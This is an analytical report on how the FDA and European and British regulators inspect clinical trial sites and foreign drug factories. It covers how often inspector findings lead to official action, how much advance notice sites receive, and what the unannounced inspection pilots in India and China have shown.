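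Many of the 15 inspectors whom GAO interviewed found the process frustrating. Ten said they had to gather extra evidence or hold several discussions with reviewers to support a recommendation for official action. Four said they also had only five days to write the report and have their supervisor review it, instead of the usual 30. Six thought that the FDA was not holding some sites or other parties accountable for conduct the inspectors found concerning. GAO chose these inspectors to represent different positions and lengths of service, so the numbers don't show how common such views are among the hundred or so who do this work.

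The extra work could also affect what inspectors recommend. An inspector who has to produce more evidence in less time to support a tougher recommendation, and who expects reviewers to reject it more often than not, has a reason to recommend only voluntary action in borderline cases. GAO did not examine whether this happens. If it does, the downgrade rate understates how often the final result is milder than the inspector's findings warrant.

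Official action has also become rarer. It followed between 3 and 7 percent of inspections each year from fiscal year 2012 to 2017, but only about 1 to 2 percent from 2018 to 2020. Officials could not give GAO a specific reason, but they mentioned the greater expertise of the separate group of research inspectors, and changes in how the industry monitors trials, which may have improved compliance. More lenient reviewers or a different choice of sites would also produce such a decline. Inspecting a random sample of sites each year would at least rule out the choice of sites as an explanation.

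### Action on the data

FDA officials stressed to GAO that the result of an inspection is separate from the decision about whether to use the site's data. Whatever the result, the drug's review team can leave out the data, ask the company for more information or request further inspections. When the team leaves data out, it repeats the analysis without them to see whether the drug still appears safe and effective. If the drug does, the FDA can approve it and may work with the company on what the label should say about the smaller number of patients.

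In a preliminary analysis, the FDA found that its drug centre's reviewers had recommended steps of this kind for 21 percent of the brand-name applications that received inspections from fiscal year 2015 to 2019. That figure counts applications, whereas the 3 percent that end in official action are inspections. If the FDA inspects four sites per application, and each inspection has about a 6 percent chance of prompting such a step, about 21 percent of applications will have at least one. So the FDA may act on the data about twice as often as it takes official action. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different years and different kinds of inspection, and reviewers may request more information even when nobody did anything wrong.

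Excluding a site's data protects future users of the drug from a decision based on bad evidence. It does much less to stop the doctor from repeating the misconduct in another trial. Unless the FDA also sends a warning letter or begins disqualification, the next sponsor may never hear of it.

### Generic-drug studies

The odds are different for bioequivalence studies of generic drugs. A typical application contains only one or two of these studies, so if one has false data, the FDA is much more likely to inspect it. GAO reported that the agency has no formal tool for choosing among them, but Davila's *CREST Site Selection Model Overview*, a set of FDA training slides, describes a model that uses set risk factors for this choice, so the agency does follow a method.

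Some physical evidence is also more likely to survive. Under FDA's *21 CFR Part 320*, companies or their contractors must keep reserve samples of the drugs used in certain studies, generally for at least five years after approval. They must keep enough for the FDA to run all the required release tests five times. The FDA can use these samples to check what was in the tablets, but not whether the blood samples came from the right volunteers.

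Most of these studies are exempt from the rules on following the protocol and keeping records, so the FDA has difficulty acting on what its inspectors find. Six of the inspectors told GAO that most of the problems they see can't be cited as deficiencies. The FDA also can't disqualify those who ran the study, although it can disqualify a clinical investigator in an ordinary drug trial. Because most of the problems are not violations, they typically don't appear in the FDA's public database of inspection findings, so other companies may hire the same contractor without knowing about them. The agency's remaining option is to take the findings into account when it reviews the generic drug.

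Nearly a quarter of the FDA's clinical research inspections are of bioequivalence and similar studies, and up to 70 percent of those concern generics subject only to the limited rules. So in up to about one inspection in six, the FDA can't take official action on most of what could go wrong in how the study was conducted. Without this restriction, the overall rate would be somewhat higher than 3 percent.

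The FDA has been planning to close the gap for years. *HHS proposes updates to patient labeling, BA/BE study regulation* (Oakes, 2021) reported that the department had listed a proposal by March 2021 to amend the existing rules and add a new part 321 on how researchers must conduct these studies. When GAO published its report, the FDA planned to issue the proposal in April 2024. HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), published that September, still listed it as a proposal planned for January 2026.

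The regulations still contained the exemption in September 2026. Agencies often miss the dates in these agendas, sometimes by several years (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). Officials told GAO that revising a regulation typically takes three to five years and can take ten. The FDA has also issued draft guidance on data integrity in bioequivalence studies. According to Citeline's *Data Integrity*, the guidance makes the company that applies for approval ultimately responsible for the data, even if a contractor ran the study. But guidance is not binding, so an inspector can't cite a site for ignoring it.

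### Multiplying the odds

The example below combines the steps for one dishonest clinical investigator in a brand-name drug trial with 100 sites, four of which the FDA inspects. Two of the values are assumptions, and the other two rest partly on assumptions.

| Step | Chance | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers choose the site | 18 percent | Calculated, assuming that the ranking makes this site five times as likely a choice as any other |
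| The evidence still exists | 80 percent | Assumed |
| The inspector finds it and recommends official action | 50 percent | Assumed |
| The drug centre upholds the recommendation | 40 percent | GAO's average for all such recommendations, assumed to hold for this case |

The chance that misconduct at a site is caught and acted on is 0.18 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40, or about 2.9 percent. Each value is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did, so they can be multiplied even though the steps may influence one another.

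The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the ranking doesn't help identify the site, and the site has the same 4 percent chance as any other, the product falls to 0.6 percent. If the doctor's fraud is blatant, the reviewers will probably uphold the finding more often than average. If they uphold it 90 percent of the time, the product rises to about 6.5 percent. The chance that the FDA takes any action in response to an inspection, including leaving out the data, can't be higher than about 7 percent here, because that is the chance that an inspector finds the evidence.

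Doubling the number of inspections to eight would raise the chance of choosing the site to about 34 percent and the combined probability to 5.4 percent. The FDA would gain about as much if its reviewers upheld 80 percent of recommendations instead of 40, and this would take far fewer extra inspectors. Upholding more recommendations would be an improvement only if the additional findings were sound. Inspectors could legitimately raise the share upheld by gathering stronger evidence on site. Clearer protocols could also raise it, since reviewers can't call something a deficiency if the protocol allowed it.

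A credible complaint raises the chance of official action more than any of these measures, because the FDA can then send an inspector specifically to that site. If it does, and the other values are unchanged, the chance would be 16 percent. The inspector would also know what to look for and so should be more likely to find it. According to GAO, most referrals to the drug centre are reports that institutional review boards are required to submit.

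### Whether low odds can deter

Inspections can also prevent misconduct at sites that no inspector visits, if doctors there fear being caught. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in 1968. A rational person will break a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A regulator can therefore make up for a low chance of punishment with high penalties, which cost less than additional inspections.

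With odds of 2.9 percent, the penalty would have to be about 35 times the gain to make misconduct a bad bet. A doctor who earned $10,000 by inventing patients would have to stand to lose about $350,000. The FDA's usual measures may not cost that much. A warning letter is public and embarrassing. Disqualification is harsher, but it may cost little to a doctor who takes part in only one study and earns a living by treating patients. Criminal prosecution for fraud would be a much heavier penalty, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

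Raising the penalties has its own problems. Very harsh penalties would be unfair to people who made honest mistakes. Reviewers may also demand more evidence before approving official action that they know will ruin someone, which would lower the odds of action further. And research on ordinary crime suggests that harsher punishment is a weak substitute for catching more people. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the harshness of the punishment. Doctors may respond differently from ordinary criminals, but there is no obvious reason to think they care less about the odds of being caught.

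The theory also applies only to people who weigh a gain against a penalty. It does not cover a nurse who forgets to record a side effect, or a doctor who misreads the rules on who may enrol. Training and monitoring are more likely to prevent such errors than the threat of an inspection.

Doctors who cheat in many trials face higher odds of official action. If each trial carries a 2.9 percent chance, the chance that the FDA acts at least once over ten trials is about 25 percent. Sponsors have even more reason to worry, because the FDA inspects at least a few sites for almost every original application, and if it excludes data or asks for more, the sponsor may lose months of sales. The threat of inspection probably influences trial sites mainly through the sponsors, which have the money to monitor their sites and can refuse to hire a doctor again.

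## How much warning do trial sites get?

When the FDA inspects an American trial site as part of reviewing an application, it usually calls the site a few days before the inspector arrives. It usually gives foreign sites more notice. An American site that the FDA suspects of breaking the rules usually gets no warning.

### Notice by type of inspection

The FDA generally announces inspections that support a marketing application up to five days before they start, as Coquia told clinical investigators in a 2023 presentation. For-cause inspections are generally unannounced. An asterisk on Coquia's slide qualifies this, apparently because the FDA generally announces foreign inspections. If so, a foreign site under suspicion usually gets notice that an American site would not.

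Five days may not be a strict limit. According to *FDA Inspections*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, clinical investigators there usually get less than two weeks' notice, which suggests that some get more than five days. University Hospitals, a hospital group in Ohio, gives its staff the five-day figure, but its wording nearly matches the FDA's slides, so this is probably not separate evidence.

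During the call, the inspector and the site discuss which protocols the inspection will cover, where the records are, how to get into the computer systems and how long the visit will last. UCSF advises its researchers to ask whether the visit is routine or for-cause, so it evidently expects a call before some for-cause inspections. It then advises them to tell the sponsor, the review board's staff and the university's compliance office, which gives those parties time to prepare too.

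Some institutions learn of an inspection before the doctor being inspected does. Under FDA instructions from about 2008, the agency notified the Department of Veterans Affairs in writing when it assigned an inspection at one of the department's hospitals, and the inspector was to contact the hospital's director before the visit. The instructions did not exempt for-cause inspections, so the FDA could surprise the doctor only if the department and the director didn't tell the doctor about the visit.

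### The guidance of December 2025

The 2022 law that clarified the FDA's powers over research also required the agency to publish guidance on how it inspects. The FDA issued a draft in June 2024 and the final version in December 2025. In the final version, the agency says it generally announces both domestic and foreign inspections in advance. It contacts foreign sites earlier because its staff need country clearance, official permission to travel there on government business. It may skip the announcement, at home or abroad, if notice "may impact the inspection". The agency does not specify how many days' notice it gives and refers readers to its operations manual and its instructions for each type of inspection.

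The draft contained the same rule and exception. The FDA received 15 comments on it, mainly from industry, and the commenters' interests included the logistics of notice. The agency added detail about announcements to the final version but did not change who generally gets them.

In the draft, the FDA also said that a site can't delay an inspection by failing to acknowledge the notice. Inspectors may also withhold the specific reason for the visit until the opening meeting.

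The exception is broad, because almost any notice could affect an inspection and the FDA does not have to suspect fraud to use the exception. The guidance is also non-binding and gives sites no right to a warning. The FDA could therefore make some routine inspections unannounced without a new law.

Notice has not always been the general rule. In an operations manual archived in January 2009, the FDA required it for medical device inspections and for research inspections of sponsors and their monitors, but otherwise left the decision to the local field office. According to *BIMO Routine Inspections Will Be Pre-Announced*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, the FDA's device centre at one time introduced a policy of giving about five days' notice of routine research inspections. Before that, the centre presumably did not routinely announce them.

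The FDA usually warns both American and foreign trial sites before inspecting them, and the main difference is how long they have to prepare. Critics complain that the agency warns foreign firms and surprises American ones, but their complaint is about drug factories. At trial sites, only for-cause inspections seem to follow this pattern, and they are a minority.

### Reasons for giving notice

The FDA calls ahead mainly to make sure that the right records and staff will be there. By the time of an inspection, the trial is often long over and the files may be in a warehouse. If the records are electronic, the hospital may have to set up an account so the inspector can view them. An inspector who came unannounced could spend the first day waiting.

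If an inspector arrives unannounced, the clinical investigator may be in surgery or on holiday, and often nobody else can explain how the site ran the study. A few days' notice also lets the investigator move appointments, so the inspection disrupts patient care less.

Lost time is a bigger problem abroad. In 2010, inspectors had about a week for each foreign trip, so a day spent waiting for files would have taken up at least a fifth of their working time.

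Visas and country clearance are a weaker reason for warning foreign sites early. The FDA has to plan the trip well ahead to get them, but it applies to governments, not the trial site. In principle, it could get the visas and clearance first and then call the site five days before the visit, as it does at home. This would not work where a visa requires an invitation from the site, or where local officials tell the site about the visit.

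### What a site can do with five days

The case against notice is that a dishonest site can use the time to hide evidence. How much it can hide depends on who holds the evidence:

- Paper records that only the site holds, such as consent forms, visit worksheets and drug ledgers, are the easiest to change. Staff can add a missing signature and backdate it.
- Electronic records are harder to change unnoticed if the system keeps an audit trail. A burst of edits between the call and the visit would itself look suspicious.
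- The site can't change data that the sponsor, the FDA or an outside laboratory already has. It can only try to make its own records match them.
- Staff can agree on what to tell the inspector. Patients are harder to coach, and inspectors in the European Union may contact them directly under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/556* (2017).

The FDA can make advance notice less useful to a site by not revealing which patient files it will read. A site with sloppy records then has to tidy all of them or risk inspectors reading the ones it left alone. This doesn't stop a doctor who invented two patients, because the doctor already knows which two files are false.

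Advance notice is more useful to a dishonest doctor when inspections are rare. The site has had two or three years to hide any fraud before it gets five days' notice, but the doctor has little reason to do that work early if an inspection is unlikely. Suppose it takes a week to make a set of false records consistent. If inspectors came unannounced, the doctor would have to spend that week on every trial to be safe. With notice, the doctor can wait for the call and will probably never have to do the work.

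For a single inspection, however, surprise is worth much more at a site that the FDA already suspects. In the earlier example of one dishonest doctor among 100 sites, the evidence had an 80 percent chance of surviving until the inspector came. Suppose unannounced visits raised this to 100 percent:

| Inspection | Visits needed | Chance of official action with notice | Chance without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
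| Supporting an application | 4 | 2.9 percent | 3.6 percent |
| For-cause, after an accurate complaint | 1 | 16 percent | 20 percent |

Four surprise visits for an application would add 0.7 percentage points, and a single surprise visit after a complaint would add 4 points. These numbers are illustrative. Surprise might also help inspectors recognise the evidence, since staff would have no time to rehearse, and that would increase the gain in both rows. The comparison supports the FDA's practice of using surprise mainly in for-cause inspections, where a wasted day is also easier to justify. But it leaves out deterrence, which is the better argument for making at least a few routine inspections unannounced.

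### Notice in the European Union

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates trial inspections for drugs that companies want to sell throughout the European Union, and inspectors from the member countries carry them out. EMA's *Guidance for applicants/MAHs involved in GMP, GCP and GVP inspections* (2022) sets out a procedure that makes surprise inspections almost impossible. The company applying for approval must tell the chosen sites about the inspection and make sure they are ready. The company and each site must then state in writing that they accept the inspection and will give the inspectors direct access to all the documents they need, including medical records. If the inspectors don't have this statement before they set off, the inspection may not go ahead.

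The statement is due within ten working days of the notification, unless the company and the lead inspector agree otherwise. The company must also send the inspectors many documents, including data on individual patients, reports by the sponsor's monitors and a list of departures from the protocol. EMA's *Procedure for Preparing GCP Inspections Requested by the EMEA* (2007), which uses the agency's former abbreviation, gave inspectors 20 days to prepare once the documents arrived. Its model letters propose dates to the sponsor and the doctor and ask the sponsor to report any difficulty with them. If inspectors still work at roughly this pace, sites get several weeks' notice.

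Outside the European Union, inspectors depend even more on the company. According to EMA's *Guidance for the preparation of good clinical practice inspections* (2017), they may need to inform the local authorities, and the company may help with flights, local transport and hotels. A company that helps arrange their travel knows about the inspection in advance. The sponsor may also have to provide a translator, which is a separate weakness because the inspectors then question staff through someone the sponsor chose.

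The EMA asks for written consent partly because inspectors need access to confidential medical records. A site abroad can presumably turn European inspectors away, but the EMA warns that obstruction may be grounds for rejecting the company's data. This threat works only if the company needs the data for its application, so it would do little at a site whose trial the company had already abandoned.

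Article 8 of the European Commission's implementing regulation allows unannounced inspections of trials "where necessary", but doesn't define when that is. EMA tells inspectors that some inspections may be unannounced, but gives no criteria. Each country's inspectorate therefore has considerable discretion, at least within its own borders.

### Notice in Britain

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) mostly inspects the organisations that run trials, and may visit one or two of their trial sites as part of the same inspection. According to the MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*, updated in April 2026, an organisation usually gets a notice and has 30 days to send a dossier listing its trials, staff, procedures and contractors. The agency then tries to agree on a date with the organisation, but sets one itself if that fails. Organisations therefore probably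 have a month or more to prepare, though the MHRA does not specify when it informs the trial sites.

The dossier lets the inspectors plan their questions and choose trials to examine. Occasionally the lead inspector decides after reading it that no inspection is necessary. An agency that always came unannounced would have to get this information some other way.

The MHRA also carries out for-cause inspections, which it calls triggered inspections, after a report from a whistleblower, another regulator or the organisation itself. Even for these, it gives little or no notice only "in rare circumstances", whereas the FDA generally gives American sites no notice of for-cause inspections. Surprise is less useful if the organisation reported the problem itself, because it already expects questions. After a tip from a whistleblower, surprise could matter a great deal, and advance notice might also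 lead the organisation to search for the person who complained.

The MHRA inspects drug factories under a separate programme, in which it uses short-notice and unannounced inspections to investigate serious risks to public health "without obstruction". Short notice there may mean a few days, according to the MHRA's *An Inspector Calls* (2017). The FDA ordinarily gives American trial sites about the same amount of notice.

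| Inspection of clinical research | Usual notice | When inspectors come unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, for an application, in the United States | Up to five days | If notice might affect the inspection |
| FDA, for-cause, in the United States | None | Generally |
| FDA, abroad | Longer than in the United States | If notice might affect the inspection |
| EMA | Probably several weeks | "Where necessary" |
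| MHRA, routine | Probably a month or more | No stated criteria |
| MHRA, triggered | Some notice | In rare circumstances |

Under these published rules, the FDA gives domestic trial sites less warning than the other two agencies do. The rules don't show how often each agency uses its power to inspect unannounced.

### Protecting evidence after the call

Regulators that give notice can still make evidence harder to destroy. EMA requires companies with ongoing trials to tell the chosen sites that, from the day the inspection is announced, they must not destroy leftover trial drug or return it to the sponsor. Inspectors can then count the leftover drug and compare it with the doses in the patients' records. This can be strong evidence, as it was in the Florida case.

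The EMA's rule doesn't stop a site from rewriting its paper ledger. To guard against that, inspectors would need a copy from before the site had time to change it. The FDA has the power to demand records before an inspection, so it could use the call to have the site send its drug ledger and audit trail the same day. The site would then have hours instead of days to alter them, and the inspector could compare the copies with the originals on arrival.

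Notice can also remove a site's excuse for missing documents. The MHRA expects organisations to have the trial master file, the full set of documents on how a trial was run, ready for inspectors. If the file is unavailable or too incomplete to inspect, the agency can treat that as a critical finding, its most serious grade. This rule is much fairer to a clinic that had a month to fetch its files from a warehouse than to one that had no warning. The FDA's reviewers could also be stricter about documents that turn up only after an inspection if the site knew beforehand which records the inspector would want.

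## What happened when the FDA tried unannounced inspections in India and China?

The FDA has run two pilots of unannounced inspections abroad, one in India from 2014 to 2015 and one in India and China since 2022. Both covered drug factories, not trial sites. The FDA ended the first without properly evaluating it. The second was still unfinished in March 2026, ten months after the agency announced it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories.

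### Notice at factories before the pilots

The FDA almost always inspects American drug factories unannounced, but it used to give foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. GAO first reported this difference in December 2019. In GAO's later testimony to a Senate committee, *COVID-19 Complicates Already Challenged FDA Foreign Inspection Program*, Denigan-Macauley (2020) warned that the notice may have let foreign manufacturers fix problems before the inspectors came.

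How much notice a factory got depended on where its inspectors were based. These are the FDA's estimates for fiscal year 2018:

| Inspectors | Usual notice | Share of inspections in China | Share of inspections in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the FDA's local office | 0 to 5 days | 27 percent | 10 percent |
| Staff based in the United States | Generally 12 weeks | 73 percent | 90 percent |

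The 27 and 10 percent are the shares of inspections that involved local staff, not the shares that were unannounced, because local staff sometimes gave several days' notice. Nobody knows how many inspections were unannounced, because the FDA did not systematically record this until it added a field to its database in June 2020. If the US-based staff always gave notice, at most about 41 inspections in China and 25 in India were unannounced that year, together 7 percent of the FDA's 935 foreign factory inspections.

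The FDA gave foreign factories notice for much the same practical reasons as it did foreign trial sites. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), a talk by an FDA official, also cites the inspectors' safety. Inspectors from the United States usually visited several factories on a three-week trip, sometimes in three countries, so they could not easily wait if a factory was closed.

Some factories did use their time dishonestly. GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022) describes a Chinese factory where an inspector questioned staff about their documents and learned that they had falsified several for the inspection, including production records for several products and reports on whether equipment had been cleaned properly. Because the inspector discovered the falsification, the case doesn't show how often factories succeed in deceiving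 inspectors.

### The first initiative in India

In January 2014, the FDA cut the notice for factory inspections in India to one business day or less. FDA and State Department staff in India helped with visa invitation letters and hotel bookings. The FDA had previously involved the factories in these arrangements, which made surprise inspections impossible.

In her 2019 book *Bottle of Lies*, the journalist Katherine Eban credits the initiative to Altaf Lal, who headed the FDA's office in India. She reports that the share of inspections ending in official action rose by almost 60 percent. This is the best-known result of either pilot, but it is weak evidence that surprise caused the increase.

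The figure compares inspections before and during the initiative, and notice was probably not the only thing that changed. According to an undated trade notice, *FDA increases Number of unannounced Inspections*, the FDA turned to surprise visits because it was finding more and more violations at Indian companies. An agency already worried about a country's factories may also choose more suspicious ones to inspect, send tougher inspectors and examine records more closely. Any of these changes would raise the share of bad results, even if the factories still had 12 weeks' notice.

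Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the FDA inspected 200 Indian factories in each period, and the share ending in official action rose from 10 to 16 percent. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7 percent of the time.

The FDA ended the initiative in August 2015. It told GAO that it lacked an adequate protocol or evaluation criteria for an initiative limited to one country. It also wanted to analyse the data it had collected, to learn how the initiative had affected its own resources, companies in India and its other foreign inspections. But an agency that has not decided beforehand what to measure, and against what, will struggle to learn much from its data. GAO reports no results from the FDA's analysis.

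The FDA kept two of the initiative's practices. It stopped involving factories in its travel arrangements, and it began having colleagues brief inspectors before each visit.

### The pilot ordered by Congress

Congress set aside $3.5 million of the FDA's budget for fiscal year 2021 for new pilots of unannounced and short-notice inspections in India and China, and told the agency to build on its 2014 initiative. In December 2022, it passed a law with more detailed instructions and another $10 million, according to Eglovitch (2023), in *Omnibus spending bill expands FDA's unannounced foreign inspections pilot*. The law requires the FDA to compare the number and type of violations found with and without notice, weigh the costs and benefits of each kind of inspection, and identify obstacles to unannounced inspections. The agency must publish its findings within 180 days of the pilot's end.

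According to *Medical Products Inspectorates Keynote Address* (Miller, 2024), the FDA launched a three-phase pilot of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in February 2024 that the first phase was complete in India and just starting in China.

In this pilot, "unannounced" includes short notice of up to 72 hours, though some factories get less than an hour. The factories in the comparison group get at least eight weeks. The FDA plans about 250 inspections of each kind across the two countries. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) gives the numbers that the FDA had started by May 2024:

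| Country | Unannounced | Pre-announced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 94 | 20 | 114 |
| China | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Both | 110 | 32 | 142 |
| Planned for both | about 250 | about 250 | about 500 |

After more than two years, the FDA had done 44 percent of the unannounced inspections planned for the pilot but only 13 percent of the pre-announced ones. The pilot can't show what difference advance notice makes without the pre-announced inspections for comparison.

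Officials blamed the slow start in China on pandemic travel restrictions, a new visa process and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security. The pilot also needed more staff than expected. Most foreign inspections used to need only one inspector, but the FDA decided for safety reasons to send two to every unannounced inspection.

By October 2025 the pilot was about 61 percent complete, according to Sweeney. At a conference in March 2026, she put it at about 62 percent (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*). If these are percentages of the 500 planned inspections, the FDA did roughly 160 pilot inspections in the 17 months to October 2025, but only a handful in the next four months.

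The FDA appears not to have published any comparison of what announced and unannounced inspections found. It completed an internal evaluation of the first phase in India in April 2023, and the findings GAO reports from it are about logistics. Twice, inspectors arrived to find another country's regulator already there, which caused no difficulty. Two other inspections could not go ahead as planned. One factory had gone out of business, and the other, which was already under an import alert that lets the FDA stop its products at the border, had staff who said they weren't ready for an inspection. In both cases the FDA sent the inspectors to a different factory the next day, which matters because the fear of wasted trips was one of the reasons for giving notice.

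### Whether the pilot can give an answer

GAO had criticised the pilot before it began. As of September 2021, the FDA had not finalised the design, and GAO recommended that it follow five practices for pilot programmes:

- setting clear and measurable objectives
- deciding what information to collect and how
- planning how to analyse it
- working out whether the results would apply more widely
- keeping the people affected informed

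In its 2024 report, GAO found that the FDA had adopted all five practices. The agency was collecting data on the time and money each inspection took, surveying the inspectors and recording what they observed. This is a great improvement on the first initiative, but the comparison could still be misleading, depending on several details of how the agency runs the inspections.

To compare announced and unannounced inspections fairly, the two groups of factories have to be alike. The FDA normally chooses factories for routine inspection with a model that scores them on their products, their history and the time since their last inspection. If it sent surprise inspectors to the riskier factories, unannounced inspections would look more effective than they are. The simplest safeguard is to make one list of factories and randomly choose which ones get notice.

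A fair comparison also needs similar teams of inspectors. Two people usually notice more than one, so if the FDA sends two inspectors to unannounced inspections and one to the others, it will find more problems at the unannounced ones even if surprise makes no difference. The agency also expected its specialists in foreign inspections to do most of the pilot's work. If less experienced colleagues did more of the pre-announced inspections, that would also make unannounced inspections look more effective.

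Official action is an obvious outcome to measure, but here too reviewers often downgrade what inspectors recommend. They downgraded 41 percent of recommendations for foreign factories from fiscal year 2018 to 2020. They can do this if, for example, the factory has corrected the problem or promised to, so the final result depends partly on how well the company responds. Counting the inspectors' written observations avoids this problem, but it gives a missing signature the same weight as a contaminated product. Reviewers could instead grade the observations by severity without knowing whether the inspection was announced.

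Finally, the pilot needs enough inspections. A common approximation for the number required in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of inspections that end in official action with and without notice. The constant 7.85 gives the pilot an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. About 11 percent of foreign factory inspections ended in official action from fiscal year 2018 to 2020. If the share rose to 20 percent without notice, the formula gives 250 inspections per group, which is what the FDA plans. If it rose only to 15 percent, the FDA would need about 1,100 per group, more than four times the planned number.

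So the pilot can detect a large effect on official action, but it would probably miss a moderate one. With the 110 and 32 inspections it had in May 2024, the share leading to official action would have had to rise to about 31 percent for the same chance of detection. The FDA could detect smaller effects by comparing the number of observations per inspection, since a count carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome.

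### The expansion of May 2025

On 6 May 2025, without waiting for the pilot's results, the FDA announced plans to expand unannounced inspections at foreign factories making food, essential medicines and other medical products for Americans. Commissioner Martin Makary said that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". The agency also said it would clarify its policies so that inspectors refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. On 5 May, President Trump had signed an executive order that promoted domestic drug production and called for more inspections of foreign factories.

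The law firm Cooley noted in *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) that the policy could in principle cover every foreign factory that makes FDA-regulated products. But Eglovitch and Mezher wrote in *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* (2025) that the FDA did not say how many unannounced inspections it would do, or in which countries, and that it had reportedly paused the existing pilot a few weeks earlier. The agency had laid off thousands of employees on 1 April, including many who arranged inspectors' travel, and was trying to hire some of them back.

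The best figures on what followed come from two FDA officials. In August 2026, Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, gave the number of inspections by the agency's offices in India and China and the share that were unannounced. The last two columns follow from those figures:

| Office and fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced | With notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
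| India, 2025 | 139 | 47 percent | about 65 | about 74 |
| India, 2026 to date | 76 | 87 percent | about 66 | about 10 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 19 percent | about 36 | about 156 |
| China, 2026 to date | 114 | 61 percent | about 70 | about 44 |

In China, the office nearly doubled its unannounced inspections in about ten months. In India, the office did about as many as in the whole previous year, and the unannounced share rose mainly because it did far fewer announced inspections. If both offices kept the same pace to the end of the fiscal year, total inspections would fall by about a third in India and nearly 30 percent in China. The offices may have done fewer inspections because surprise visits took up so much staff time, but Miller and Zeta don't explain the drop.

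The numbers also leave out inspections by staff who fly in from the United States, who did about 90% of all foreign factory inspections in 2019. The numbers may include inspections of food and device factories, since Miller and Zeta don't limit them to drugs. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* confirms that unannounced drug inspections in the two countries rose from a year earlier.

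The expansion could make the pilot harder to finish. The FDA still needs pre-announced inspections for comparison, and its India office now does very few. It could use older inspections instead, but then it would again be comparing inspections from different years, which was the weakness of the first initiative.

#### Findings so far

Since the expansion, the FDA has sent several warning letters after unannounced inspections. One went to Alchymars, an Indian maker of drug ingredients, according to RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers in US, Japan and India for GMP issues*. These cases show that surprise inspections find violations, but not whether an inspector would have missed the same violations if the FDA had given 12 weeks' notice.

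A longer trend points the other way, though it is no better as evidence. Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026), a news summary from an Indian coaching company, reports that the share of Indian factory inspections ending in official action fell from 12 percent in 2015 to 8 percent in 2025. Inspections became more frequent and less predictable over the same period. The fall could mean that surprise exposed few hidden violations, or that factories improved, perhaps because they could no longer count on a warning. The FDA therefore can't judge the policy by this number alone.

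#### Staffing

The FDA has too few inspectors to expand inspections quickly. Vacancies among its drug factory inspectors doubled from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024, according to GAO. The agency hired 105 people into its general pool, by far the largest group of these inspectors, from October 2021 to June 2024, but lost 105 from it over the same period. Four of the seven posts at its offices in India were vacant, as were seven of the nine in China. In fiscal year 2023, the FDA did 1,065 drug factory inspections worldwide, 36 percent fewer than in 2019.

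The law firm Sidley warned in *US FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025) that the layoffs and cost-cutting could make recruitment even harder. The FDA had 210 inspectors for human and animal drugs in October 2025. In March 2026, it had just over 200 and planned to add about 45. If every surprise visit takes two inspectors instead of one, the FDA needs twice as many inspectors for the same number of visits.

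The May 2025 announcement covered foreign food factories, but six months later *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) reported that FDA inspections of those factories had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, apart from the pandemic. About two dozen current and former officials blamed staff cuts.

#### Objections from industry

The American trade association for generic drug makers, AAM (2026), objects to demands for more unannounced inspections of foreign factories, arguing that the people making them misunderstand the quality of generic medicines. AAM has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is right that a rule for all foreign factories puts well-run ones under suspicion. However, American factories are already subject to the same rule. And even if most generics are good, the FDA still needs a reliable way to find the factories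 whose products are not.

The stronger objection is that unannounced inspections may require more staff, so an agency with a fixed number of inspectors may have to choose between visiting more factories with notice and fewer without. If an unannounced inspection takes twice the staff, it would have to find twice as much to be worth it, leaving deterrence aside. The pilot is supposed to measure both how much staff the inspections take and how much they find, but the FDA expanded the policy before it had either number.

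### Are violations twice as common abroad?

The FDA justified the expansion by saying that it had found serious deficiencies abroad "more than twice as often" as in domestic inspections, even though foreign firms receive advance notice. It gave no numbers, time period or definition of "serious".

GAO's figures for drug factories don't support the claim. From fiscal year 2018 to 2020, 244 of 2,286 foreign inspections (10.7 percent) ended in official action, compared with 203 of 1,812 domestic inspections (11.2 percent). Inspectors found at least some deficiencies in 66 percent of foreign inspections and 64 percent of domestic ones. For fiscal years 2012 to 2018, GAO found official action in about 8 percent of foreign inspections and 7 percent of domestic ones.

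The FDA's claim could be correct if it used later years or included food and medical devices. It could also be correct for particular countries, since GAO found that official action was more common in India and China than in the United States. But even a correct ratio wouldn't show that foreign factories are twice as bad, because the FDA does not choose factories at random.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that at home and abroad alike, 8 percent of routine inspections and 40 percent of for-cause inspections find serious problems. If a tenth of domestic inspections and half of foreign ones are for-cause, the results are:

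- Domestic: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 11.2 percent
- Foreign: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 40 = 24 percent

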